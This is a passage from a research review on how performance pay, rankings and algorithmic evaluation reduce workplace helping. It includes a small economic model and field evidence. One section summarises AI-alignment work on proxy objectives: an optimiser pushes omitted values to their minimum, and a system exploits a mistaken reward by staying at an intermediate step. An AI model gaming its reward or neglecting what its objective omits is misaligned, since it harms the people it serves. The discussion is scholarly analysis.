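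More direct evidence on pay comes from a professional services firm that judged employees by their results. Social Science Space's *The Cost of Being a Good Citizen* (2012) describes how the management researcher Diane Bergeron and three colleagues analysed archival data on 3,680 of the firm's employees. Time spent on core work mattered more than time spent on citizenship behaviour for performance evaluations, salary increases, promotion and speed of advancement. Among employees who spent the same time on core work, those who spent more time on citizenship behaviour got smaller raises and advanced more slowly.

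Yet the same employees tended to get better performance evaluations. In *Organizational Wives*, a review of research on the career costs of helping, Bergeron (2025) recalls how an attorney explained the difference: "They kind of pat you on the back". Managers at the attorney's firm apparently noticed and approved of the work, but the attorney said it didn't count towards promotions or bonuses.

The study appeared three years before Lee and colleagues introduced the term algorithmic management. An organisation can evidently overlook this work without AI, by tying rewards to measured results. However, the findings are correlations. Employees whom clients rarely asked for may have had more time for mentoring and committees, and might have advanced slowly anyway. Comparing people with equal hours of core work only partly solves this problem, because the quality of that work may still differ.

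Universities provide a second example. *The dual effects of organizational citizenship behavior* (Bergeron, Ostroff and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 622 faculty members at research universities, where careers depend heavily on publications. Those who did more citizenship work for their own university published less and had worse career outcomes. In a later review, Bergeron describes the effect as getting stuck at associate professor. Faculty who did more service for the wider profession were more productive and had better careers. One likely reason is that work for a journal or a scholarly society brings contacts and a reputation, while work on a university's own committees mostly benefits the university.

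### Who does the work that goes unrewarded?

Each member of a group would rather someone else volunteered for a task that helps everyone except the person who does it. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) studied who volunteers. They define a low-promotability task as one that benefits the organisation but is unlikely to affect the worker's evaluation or advancement. Such tasks overlap with citizenship behaviour, but they can also be part of the job.

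The field data come from a large public university that emailed 3,271 faculty members to ask for volunteers for faculty senate committees. Overall, 3.7% volunteered, including 7.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men. Women made up about a quarter of the faculty and 37.5% of the committee members. These figures don't explain the difference, since women might have been more interested in the senate's work.

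Babcock and colleagues set up a game with 150 students in anonymous groups of three. Each group had two minutes for one member to volunteer by clicking a button. If nobody did, everyone got $1, but if somebody did, the volunteer got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. Over ten rounds with different partners, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

The researchers then repeated the game with all-female and all-male groups. The difference disappeared, and both sexes volunteered about 2.7 times. If women had volunteered more because they were more generous or more cautious, the all-female groups should have had more volunteers than the all-male groups. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the difference comes mainly from what people expect of each other. In a mixed group, both men and women expect a woman to volunteer, so men can wait.

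A third version added a person who saw photographs of the group and asked one member to volunteer. In mixed groups, a given woman had a 39% chance of being asked and a given man 27%. Male and female requesters both favoured women. Of those asked, 65.5% volunteered, compared with 14% of those who weren't. A manager who needs somebody to train newcomers may therefore choose a woman because she seems likely to agree, even if she is no better at training than the men.

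Men and women may also get different credit for the same help. In two experiments reported in *Same behavior, different consequences* (Heilman and Chen, 2005), men who helped at work got better evaluations and recommendations, while women who helped did not. Refusing to help lowered women's evaluations but not men's. A third study found that people regard helping at work as less optional for women, so evaluators may notice a woman's help only when it stops.

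The evidence on refusals is mixed. Babcock, Recalde and Vesterlund (2017) ran another version of the volunteering game in which the person who made the request could pay to reduce the earnings of the member they had asked. When nobody volunteered, the penalty did not depend on the member's gender. The stakes were low, with male requesters imposing average penalties of 19 cents and female requesters 6 cents, and not clicking a button is milder than refusing a colleague in person. Still, the result makes it hard to say that women are generally penalized more for declining.

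Formal recognition does not necessarily remove the difference in credit. Goizueta Business School's *The Subtle Bias in Workplace Recognition* (2026) describes a forthcoming study of a US financial services firm that recorded and rewarded extra-role work. Employees reported this work, and an "above and beyond" committee rated it and awarded bonuses. Among the 492 employees studied, women were 34% more likely than men to take part in collaborative activities, such as mentoring and building morale, and 46% less likely to take part in strategic ones, such as redesigning the firm's processes.

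Men received unusually large rewards for collaborative work, while women received little extra for it, though they did gain from strategic work. The result surprised the firm, which had already tried to remove gender bias from its evaluations. Its system recorded the work, but the committee still had to judge how much each contribution was worth, and it appears to have treated women's collaborative work as something they would have done anyway.

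Some of the research on human managers may miss such work too. Bergeron argues that researchers developed most questionnaires on citizenship behaviour with largely male samples, in some cases up to 95% men. A common item covers attending events, but none of the usual questionnaires separates attending from organising, which takes far longer and which women are more likely to do. Most of the questions also concern help with tasks, and fewer cover emotional support or settling conflicts, so it is hard to judge how much credit employees get for keeping up morale or how much that work helps the group.

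## Why would rewarding measured output reduce help?

Rewarding measured output can reduce help because effort spent on output makes helping harder. Economists call this the multitask problem. The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than paying for scores, even if the tests measure basic skills without error.

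Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teams whose members divide their effort between their own projects and shared work. They consider it dangerous to reward the individual projects when nobody can tell who contributed what to the shared work, because people may move their attention to their own projects. A score based on items per hour rewards individual work in this way.

### A small version of the model

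A worker chooses how much to produce, e, and how much to help, h. The firm pays b for each unit of output. It pays nothing for help, but the worker gets some private satisfaction, m, from each unit of it. The worker picks e and h to make this as large as possible:

be + mh − (e² + h²)/2 − γeh

The squared terms mean that each further unit of an activity is more tiring than the one before. The last term, with γ between 0 and 1, sets how much doing more of one activity makes the other harder. At γ = 0, producing more doesn't make helping harder, while at γ = 1, how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort.

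At the worker's best choice, one more unit of either activity brings in exactly as much as it costs:

b = e + γh

m = h + γe

Solving these two equations gives:

e = (b − γm)/(1 − γ²)

h = (m − γb)/(1 − γ²)

Raising the bonus rate b reduces help whenever γ is above zero, because b has a minus sign in the formula for help. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.5 and m = 0.6. Its last three columns give the gross value to the firm, e + vh, where a unit of output is worth 1 and a unit of help is worth v.

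| Bonus rate b | Output e | Help h | Value if v = 1 | Value if v = 2 | Value if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.33 |

As b rises from 0.4 to 1, output rises from 0.13 to 0.93 and help falls from 0.53 to 0.13. The worker likes helping as much as before, but helps less because producing more makes helping harder.

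Each extra unit of output reduces help by γ units, here half a unit. Gross value therefore falls whenever v is above 1/γ, which here is 2. Ana's lesson in the parts depot brought in 60 items for the 27 she gave up, so its v would be about 2.2 if teaching is as tiring as picking. That is just above the threshold, and it would have been below if Tomas had stayed for less time.

The formulas hold only while the worker does some of each activity, which here means a bonus rate between 0.3 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the worker stops helping.

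### Why better measurement can make matters worse

In a model with only one task, measuring output more accurately is good for everyone. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, gives the best bonus rate in that case as:

b = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in measured output, and c″ is how quickly further effort becomes more tiring. If pay depends on a noisy number, the worker bears risk, so the employer does better to keep the bonus low. When a scanner replaces a supervisor's guess, σ² falls and the employer can offer a higher bonus.

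Once help matters too, the best rate also depends on what help is worth. In the notation used here, the formula of Holmstrom and Milgrom becomes:

b = (1 − γv)/(1 + rσ²(1 − γ²))

Suppose an employer sets v at zero because help doesn't appear in any of the reports. With γ = 0.5 and rσ² = 1, this employer sets b at 0.57 and gets 0.42 units of help. If the firm then installs scanners that measure output perfectly, the employer raises b to 1 and help drops to 0.13. If a unit of help is really worth 3, gross value falls from 1.62 to 1.33. The joint gain to worker and firm, which also counts the worker's effort, satisfaction and exposure to risk, falls from 1.48 to 0.91 because more accurate measurement led the employer to raise the bonus without considering the lost help.

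An employer who knew v would not make this mistake. At v = 3 the formula gives a negative rate, so the firm should pay a fixed wage. The worker in this example would then only help and produce nothing, because only helping satisfies them. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, more realistically, that people on a fixed wage will do a moderate amount of work and divide it as the employer wishes.

Less help can also leave the firm better off. Suppose v is only 0.5 and the employer knows it. When the noise disappears, the best rate rises from 0.43 to 0.75 and help falls from 0.51 to 0.30, but the firm gains because the extra output is worth more than the lost help. In this model, better measurement can leave the firm worse off only if the employer doesn't know what help is worth or doesn't care.

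Both seem quite possible. The value of help mostly appears in other people's figures, as with Ana's lesson. And a manager whose own bonus depends on this month's throughput has little reason to care about resignations that another department will pay for.

Many employers seem to keep b low when important work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent ones, where individual sales were hard to measure. They also point out that in fast-food chains, a franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales, while the manager of an otherwise very similar company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit reward for sales or profit. Their explanation is that the franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and will look after it anyway, while a salaried manager with a sales bonus might not.

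Monitoring can create the incentive even without a bonus. Dadon and Zultan (2023) studied the remote-monitoring software that spread during the pandemic. They show theoretically that when a manager can see the number of completed tasks, workers have a reason to finish many meaningless tasks rather than start with the productive ones. An employer who buys a dashboard "just for information" may therefore raise b without changing anyone's contract.

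### When is it worth paying for help?

*Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) models workers who each decide how much effort to put into their own task and how much help to give others. The employer can set pay so that everyone specialises, or so that people also have a reason to help. Itoh gives a sufficient condition, based on incentive effects, for teamwork to be the better arrangement. He also shows that the employer will want either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork.

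The small model suggests one reason for this. Suppose the worker gets no satisfaction from helping and earns b = 1 for output. They produce one unit and give no help. With γ = 0.5, starting to help would cost them 0.5 per unit, so a reward for help has no effect unless it exceeds 0.5 per unit. If the firm measures help badly, a reward that large also exposes the worker to considerable risk, for which the firm has to compensate them. If the firm has to pay this much to get any help, it may as well get a lot of it.

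A score that gives helpfulness only a small weight could therefore fail to change the workers it is aimed at, those who don't yet help. Workers who already like helping would respond to a small reward, because getting started isn't what holds them back.

Another option is to split the tasks between jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A depot could pay pickers a bonus and a trainer a fixed wage. This would cover Ana's lesson with Tomas but hardly her 25 minutes at the packing bench, because nobody could have scheduled the mix-up.

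### AI systems with an incomplete objective

AI researchers have studied the same problem in systems that pursue a specified goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the designer of such a system to someone drafting a contract. Both have to translate what they want into something they can put into practice, and both do so imperfectly. The result is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the organisation wants.

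In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how much damage an incomplete objective can do. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only J < L of them. More of any attribute always makes the person better off, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for an attribute in its objective.

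The gains could still outweigh the losses, but the second theorem gives conditions under which they don't. Roughly, initially worthwhile trade-offs between attributes must eventually become harmful, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person's welfare then falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it leaves at least one out.

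Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total rises at first, then levels off and falls.

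How far this carries over to an evaluation score depends on how well a workplace fits the assumptions:

| Assumption | In Ana's depot | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective leaves out something valuable | The score counts items but not help | Yes |
| Resources are limited | A shift has a fixed number of hours | Yes |
| The system pushes its objective as far as possible | Workers do whatever raises the score | Only partly |
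| An omitted attribute can fall very low | Help disappears, or workers start to harm each other's work | No help at all is possible, but unlimited harm is not |

The third assumption fits human workers least well. The worker in the small model still gives 0.13 units of help at b = 1 because they enjoy helping, but the system in the theorem has no such preference. An employee with a mild incentive may therefore stay in the early phase where the employer gains, while stronger pressure moves the workplace closer to the case the theorem describes.

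The assumption may fit better when software does the optimising. A program that assigns tasks to maximise items per hour gives no weight to people helping each other, so it could remove the overlap between shifts or the quiet ten minutes in which Ana teaches somebody, even if everyone on the floor would like to keep them. The theorem also applies to a fixed objective, but employers can revise a score when they notice a problem, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can prevent the loss.

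A score that leaves nothing out can still cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small mistake in a reward can cause severe misalignment if the reward treats a means as an end. In its main example, a system can stay at an intermediate step and collect a small mistaken reward forever, or it can reach the real goal, collect a large reward and then earn little for a long time. Staying gives the higher average reward. The workplace equivalent would be a depot that gives points for training sessions, where employees keep holding sessions instead of doing the work the training is for. Most employees would not go that far, but the example shows the risk of adding help to a score carelessly.

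### Do workers really move their effort?

Most field experiments found that rewarding one part of a job did little or no harm to the rest. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reviews this research. Several experiments that paid workers for quantity found no fall in quality. Experiments in Kenya and India that paid teachers for their students' performance found no harm to unrewarded results. *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) also describes the evidence for the standard prediction of harm as mixed. In its own experiments, workers on piece rates did better work than workers on a flat wage.

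Hong and colleagues think many of these results arose because employers could see the unrewarded part of the job, and the employees knew it. Someone who expects to stay with a firm has good reason not to let quality drop sharply where the manager can see it, even if no bonus depends on it. A study of referees for an economics journal fits this explanation well. When the journal paid them to meet a deadline, they submitted their reports sooner, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not suffer. Their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know who they were, became slightly shorter.

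Hong and colleagues tested the theory in a setting where nobody could see the unrewarded part of the work. Their experiment involved 126 workers at five Chinese firms that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The firms inspected quality only lightly and didn't trace defects to individuals. In some periods, workers could earn a bonus for quantity, worth around 40% of their base pay. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked each unit and recorded who had made it.

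| Effect of the bonus | Hourly output | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 16.2% higher | 72.4% higher |
| Workers normally on a flat wage | 29.0% higher | 97.0% higher |
| Workers normally on piece rates | 3.7% higher | No significant change |

The defect figures are relative increases, so a rate of 2% would rise to about 3.4%. Still, they are strong evidence that people divert effort from work that nobody checks. An earlier experiment at one of the same factories found no such trade-off in tasks where managers could observe the quality of the work. Piece-rate workers probably responded little because they were already producing close to their maximum. Quality may have fallen when the firm first introduced piece rates, but the experiment could not show this.

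Help differs from both quality and quantity, and none of these experiments measured it. Whether a supervisor can see it depends on the workplace. In a small depot with a supervisor on the floor, Ana's help is visible, and she may keep helping to protect her reputation. If the firm then replaces the supervisor with a score and considers nothing else, it no longer sees her help, and the depot becomes more like the Chinese factories.

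### Bicycle messengers on commission

Burks, Carpenter and Goette (2009), in *Performance pay and worker cooperation*, studied cooperation among 252 bicycle messengers in San Francisco and four Swiss cities. Of these, 82% worked on commission, and the others earned an hourly wage or a share of their firm's revenue. Messengers on commission can gain at a colleague's expense, for example by telling the dispatcher that they have finished early to get a lucrative delivery that somebody else is closer to.

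Burks and colleagues had the messengers play a game in which one player chooses whether to cooperate and the other then responds. If both cooperated, each got $30. The second player could earn more by refusing to cooperate after the first had cooperated. The researchers classed people as egoists if they refused whatever the other player did. Messengers on commission were about 12 percentage points more likely to be egoists, and they expected less cooperation from their colleagues. In a survey, they were also less likely to agree that they try their best to help other messengers at work.

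Egoists may simply prefer to work on commission. To check this, Burks and colleagues looked only at messengers who could not choose how they were paid. These were messengers in Switzerland, where all the firms in a city used the same type of pay, and beginners in San Francisco, who could find work only at commission firms. The difference was almost the same. But in this smaller sample, the messengers who were not on commission all worked for one firm in Bern, and they may have been unusually cooperative for other reasons. The researchers also could not rule out that the firm had taken care to hire cooperative people.

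The difference appeared regardless of how long people had worked for their firm. If commission pay causes it, it probably does so quickly, more like learning a firm's rules than gradually becoming selfish. The difference was also no greater between commission and revenue-sharing firms than between commission and hourly firms, so avoiding individual commission seems to matter more than sharing revenue.

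### Promotions and rankings

Competition adds a second reason not to help, because the person who receives the help may be a rival. Drago and Garvey (1998), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, model this with the same effort costs as in the small version here. Their earlier working paper, Drago and Garvey (1993), sets out the details. Workers compete for a promotion, and s describes who gets the credit for help. At s = 0, all the credit goes to the colleague who received it, as it did with Tomas. At s = 1, the two share it equally, and at s = 2, it goes entirely to the helper. If p is the strength of the promotion incentive, then for each unit that p rises, help changes by:

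(s − 1 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

For an ordinary piece rate, the change in help is −γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.5 and s = 0, a promotion incentive cuts help by 2 units, while an equally strong piece rate cuts it by only 0.67. Even at γ = 0, where helping doesn't interfere with output, the promotion incentive still reduces help because helping improves a rival's standing. A depot that ranks its pickers gives them this same reason not to help, while one that checks everyone against a fixed threshold does not.

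Drago and Garvey tested the model with a 1988 survey of employees at 23 Australian workplaces, most of them in manufacturing. The main analysis covers 723 people in 82 workgroups. To measure help, they asked how often fellow employees refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery. Just over half answered "never". Drago and Garvey estimated the promotion incentive from how much more some members of a group earned than their experience, schooling and occupation would predict.

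People in groups with strong promotion incentives reported less help. Among groups with longer-serving members, the estimated chance that colleagues never refused fell from 51.5% to 41.6% when the incentive rose from about $30 to $63 a week. It fell only to 47.3% after allowing for the other conditions that tend to go with strong incentives. The loss was also smaller where supervisors and workgroups met often to discuss targets. Drago and Garvey treat such meetings as a sign that supervisors know who helps, which corresponds to a higher s.

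Fewer absences in these groups suggest that the incentive made people work harder at their own jobs. Differences in pay alone did not predict less help, which counts against the idea that people helped less merely out of resentment. But the survey covers only one point in time, and firms may choose weak promotion incentives where help is especially valuable. Lending a tool also takes fairly little effort. The effect on time-consuming help, such as teaching, might be larger or otherwise different.

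A trial at a large American transport company shows that a ranking can reduce even the output it measures. In *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2015) studied drivers whose trucks carried electronic recorders that scored their driving, with no bonus tied to the scores. The researchers randomised whether the company posted everyone's scores publicly or told drivers only their own. Some sites had begun a programme to build a culture of teamwork, while others still had the company's older, individualistic culture.

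Posting the scores improved fuel efficiency by 4.5% at the older sites but worsened it by 10.7% at the teamwork sites. Postings that replaced names with employee numbers had no effect, so the drivers were probably reacting to the comparison with people they knew. Blader and colleagues suggest that the best drivers at the teamwork sites eased off to avoid embarrassing their colleagues. The company had not chosen the teamwork sites at random, and nobody measured help. Still, the study gives employers who want both teamwork and a public leaderboard good reason to try them together before assuming they will get the benefits of each.

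### When output and help go together

Drago and Garvey expected piece rates to reduce help among Australian workers, as the simple model predicts, but their published article reports little effect. In their working paper, piece rates went with more help in groups whose members had worked there longer. They attribute this to such colleagues being able to return favours. If I lend you a wrench today and you lend me yours next week, a higher piece rate makes the exchange more valuable because we both earn more per item. A promotion contest offers no such benefit, because only one of us can win.

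Output and help can also be complements in a stricter sense, where doing more of one makes the other easier. For example, a technician who has just repaired a machine can explain the fault to a colleague in two minutes. In the small model, γ is negative in this case. At γ = −0.5, raising b from 0.4 to 1 increases help from 1.07 to 1.47. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that rewarding teachers for teaching basic skills becomes more attractive if doing so makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking.

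Other jobs fall between these cases, with γ close to zero, such as selling in Sandvik and colleagues' call centre, where agents could give advice between calls. Drago and Garvey suggest that in monotonous jobs, helping may even be a welcome break. But γ depends partly on how the employer organises the work. If scheduling software fills every gap between calls, giving advice starts to take time away from selling, and a previously harmless bonus could begin to reduce help.

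## Are people less willing to help when an algorithm evaluates them?

People probably help somewhat less when an algorithm evaluates them, but only one set of studies has tested this directly. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five preregistered studies with 3,153 participants. The researchers found that people had less desire to help others when an algorithm, rather than a human, carried out certain management tasks.

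The best evidence comes from a field experiment with a German van-rental company, described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024). The researchers paid about 1,000 workers from an online labour platform to write slogans for the company's social-media advertising, and randomly assigned each worker to an algorithm or a person for guidance and evaluation. Afterwards, they asked the workers to advise others on writing good slogans. Workers under the algorithm offered roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were about as good as the other group's, so a company that looked only at slogans would have missed the difference in advice.

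The multitask problem doesn't easily explain this result. Ana loses picking time when she teaches Tomas, but these workers had already finished their slogans when they gave advice. The algorithm seems to have changed how much they wanted to help. In the small model of effort, that would be a fall in m, the satisfaction a worker gets from helping. With γ = 0.5 and a bonus rate of 0.7, lowering m from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts help from 0.33 to 0.20. Evaluation software could bring a higher bonus rate at the same time. If the employer also raises the rate to 1, help falls to zero, whereas the higher rate alone would have reduced it to 0.13.

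Because the experiment had only two groups, it can't show whether the algorithm made people less helpful or the human manager made them more helpful. People may put more effort into their advice if they think a person will read it. An employer who replaces supervisors with software loses the same amount of help either way. But a firm where nobody has ever reviewed the work can't assume that help will fall by a fifth when it introduces an algorithmic score.

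The workers also did a single short job, and they advised people they had probably never met. Ana sees Tomas every day and may need his help next week, so she has reasons to help that don't depend on whether a person or an algorithm evaluates her. But she also has to live with her score for months. A short experiment can't show whether people get used to an algorithm or become less helpful under it over time.

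### Evaluation matters more than scheduling

Granulo and colleagues first surveyed workers in transport, distribution and logistics. Those under algorithmic management were less inclined to help or support co-workers, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as organisation size, job satisfaction and income. This is only a correlation. A firm that buys evaluation software may also be putting more pressure on its staff in other ways, and that pressure alone could make them less helpful.

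In the same survey, regular social interaction among workers protected against the negative effect. The researchers therefore recommend shared break rooms, rotating teams and social events. These ideas are cheap and sensible, but the survey doesn't show that adding a break room would change anything. Workers in the slogan experiment had little chance to get to know each other, so if contact does make people more willing to help, the experiment may overestimate the loss in a depot where people eat lunch together.

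In another of the studies, participants read about a manager who either evaluated performance or did the scheduling and planning, and who either worked alone or used an algorithm. The algorithm reduced participants' desire to help only when the manager used it for evaluation.

If that holds in real workplaces, some of the most common kinds of algorithmic management, such as automatic shift allocation, don't make people less willing to help. Scheduling software may still leave people no time to help, but that is probably easier to fix than unwillingness.

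In the same study, a human manager did the evaluating in every version of the story, and the algorithm still had its effect. The effect also persisted in a further study that directly tested human involvement. Employers therefore can't assume that leaving the final decision to a manager solves the problem. TUM School of Management recommends involving employees in decisions about these systems, and gives the example of IBM, which tells staff that managers can override the algorithm's recommendations on pay. This may well make the system more acceptable, but TUM's article doesn't report whether IBM's employees help each other more as a result.

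Studies based on imagined workplaces are better for comparing conditions than for estimating the size of an effect. The participants said how much they would want to help, but nobody needed their help. A written description also draws attention to the algorithm, which a busy employee might not think about for most of the day.

### Why might an algorithm change how people see their colleagues?

Granulo and colleagues attribute the effect to objectification, or seeing people as tools valued only for their usefulness. They found that algorithmic management led people to objectify others more, and that this accounted for their weaker desire to help. By this explanation, a system that treats everyone in Ana's depot as a pick rate would encourage her to see Tomas the same way.

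Surveys of platform workers have linked algorithmic management to workers feeling like tools themselves. For example, *Do algorithmically managed employees feel objectified and isolated?* (Arora, Mittal and Dhankar, 2025) examined whether objectification and isolation connect algorithmic management to disengagement among 417 gig workers in and around Delhi. But someone who feels like a tool doesn't necessarily see colleagues that way, and workers who feel badly treated by a platform may become more loyal to the other people on it.

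The closest recent test found that people did less for a different reason. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 Americans who agreed to write a fundraising message for a food bank without extra pay. They told some participants that an AI would evaluate the message and others that a group of people would. They also offered some a bonus based on the message's rating. Afterwards, everyone could write hashtags for the campaign, a task the instructions described as optional.

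AI evaluation had small and uncertain effects on writing time across all participants. The effects were much clearer among the half who gave food shortages lower priority as a social problem. In this half, people who expected an AI to evaluate them spent 36 to 40 seconds (12% to 14%) less on the message. Without the bonus, they also spent 16% less time on the hashtags. People who cared more about the cause worked just as long for an AI as for human evaluators. The bonus made people work longer in general but did not remove the difference between AI and human evaluation.

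In Abel and colleagues' study, participants thought the AI was worse at identifying effective messages, and this belief explained about a quarter of the reduction in writing time among the less committed. People who doubt an evaluator have good reason to spend less time on a message it will judge, but less reason to withhold advice it won't judge, so objectification fits the slogan experiment better. Objectification could also have contributed to the reduction in Abel and colleagues' study, most of which remains unexplained.

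The hashtags measure extra effort for a charity, so this experiment doesn't confirm that people help their colleagues less. It does suggest that any loss of help may be uneven. At a depot, workers who care about helping might still give most of the help they gave before, while those who need some encouragement might stop. The depot would then depend more heavily on a few helpers, but the average wouldn't show this.

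### What do workers expect an algorithm to notice?

Workers may also help less because they don't expect the algorithm to count their help. If Ana believes that the software can't recognise teaching, she has one less reason to teach, even if she is wrong.

In one experiment in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020), 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half of its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers had made the choices. They rated from 1 to 7 how much various factors had counted. Participants thought leadership skills, attitude towards clients and potential had counted less when the algorithm chose (4.53) than when the managers did (5.43). Ratings for profitability, hours worked and client billing did not differ.

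Participants estimated that the algorithm considered about 7.5 factors and the managers about 6, so they did not think it used less information overall. They worried that it would miss qualities that are hard to quantify. Helping colleagues was not among the factors they rated, but it would be surprising if they had thought an algorithm was better at noticing help than at noticing leadership.

Newman and colleagues then asked the staff of a large private university about a possible new system for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The 1,654 employees in the analysis read that either an algorithm or a human resources team would make the decisions. They also read that the decisions would depend on either quantities, such as hours worked and projects completed, or qualities, such as leadership and attitudes towards others.

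| What employees read | Average fairness rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| An algorithm decides | 3.35 |
| A human resources team decides | 3.52 |
| The decision considers quantities | 3.30 |
| The decision considers qualities | 3.58 |

What the system counted mattered more to employees than whether a human or an algorithm did the counting. The two effects were independent, so the algorithm also seemed fairer when it considered qualities. An employer already committed to software could therefore recover some goodwill by including them. However, both effects were small, and the employees were reacting to a proposal, not to a system that had judged them.

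Expectations also affect what people say about themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs and college places. People who expected an AI to assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed an AI would value analytical qualities more.

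In one study by Goergen and colleagues, people who wanted to join a paid research pool ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes, giving a score from 10 (most analytical) to 26 (least analytical). The median score was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for people who expected a person. In a later version, the median was 18 for people who expected an AI, 20 for those who expected a human, and 19 for those who expected an AI to do the early assessment and a human to make the final decision. Adding a human reduced the effect but didn't remove it, as in the research on helping.

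In one of the studies, participants also reported giving social considerations less weight when approaching a task under AI assessment. This result was exploratory, and applicants who describe themselves as less social may behave no differently once they have the job. But a similar shift could matter in annual reviews where employees write about their own work. If Ana thinks that software will read her review, she might describe her pick rate in detail and leave out Tomas. The software then could not credit her teaching, even if its designers had wanted it to.

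Beliefs about what an algorithm values seem fairly easy to change. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the usual pattern reversed, and people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they did for a human. When Abel and colleagues told some volunteers that the AI would judge how sympathetic and relatable the messages were, the volunteers believed it, but they didn't rate the AI as any fairer or more effective, and they didn't work any longer. Telling employees that a score values teamwork may therefore change what they write in a review more than what they do.

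Some people may prefer to have an algorithm evaluate them. Sugitani, Togawa and Motoki (2025), in *Socially excluded employees prefer algorithmic evaluation to human assessment*, found this preference among employees whom others leave out. Such employees have good reason to doubt that a human manager would notice their help or credit them for it.

### Is it the algorithm or the monitoring?

Close monitoring may discourage help whether or not an algorithm is involved. *The hidden costs of surveillance for performance and helping behaviour* (O'Donnell, Ryan and Jetten, 2013) reports an experiment with 98 people that varied the level of surveillance and whether participants shared a group identity with their leader. Under low surveillance, people offered more help to a leader from their own group than to one from another group. Under high surveillance, this extra help disappeared, and people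 produced more work but of lower quality.

The same pattern appears in *Watching over your own*, which reports two experiments with 80 and 84 participants. High surveillance made people less likely to see a leader from their own group as a member of the team. In the second experiment, it also made them less willing to work for the group. The harm seems to be greatest where relations were already good, since there was more goodwill to lose. That should concern an employer who introduces monitoring into a friendly workplace as a precaution.

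These experiments measured help for a leader or willingness to work for the group, so their results may not apply to help between colleagues. Ana could resent her manager for monitoring her and still be happy to teach Tomas. The experiments do show that it is hard to separate the effect of who evaluates workers from the effect of how closely they are watched by comparing workers with and without evaluation software. A depot that replaces a supervisor with scanners changes both. The slogan experiment comes closer to isolating the algorithm's effect, because both groups had someone or something to guide and evaluate them.

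Control by a human can do harm that control by an algorithm does not. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reports an online experiment that paired 244 workers, nearly all students, with 244 people acting as their employers. The workers earned money by moving on-screen sliders to exactly the right position. Before each of five rounds, either the employer or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to position a minimum number of sliders to be paid at all.

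Workers placed about 2.4 more sliders correctly when a human employer imposed the minimum than when the employer did not. The overall average was about 28. Whether an algorithm imposed the minimum made no detectable difference. Afterwards, workers could send some money to their employer, knowing that the researchers would triple it and that the employer could choose whether to return any. Workers were less likely to send anything if their employer had imposed the minimum. The algorithm's decision did not have this effect, presumably because workers did not take it as a sign that the employer distrusted them.

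This result also has limitations. Unlike a system that evaluates people, the algorithm chose at random, though the workers didn't know it did. The human employers chose when to impose a minimum, so the rounds with and without one may have differed in other ways. The planned analysis of the first round found no effect on output from either kind of control, and the effect of human control appeared only in the combined data from all five rounds.

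This result doesn't contradict the slogan experiment. Workers may trust a manager less for imposing a target, and people may be less generous to each other when an algorithm evaluates them. Neither experiment measured both effects, so an employer who cares about both can't infer from either one whether humans or algorithms are better overall.

### Lower pay without lower motivation

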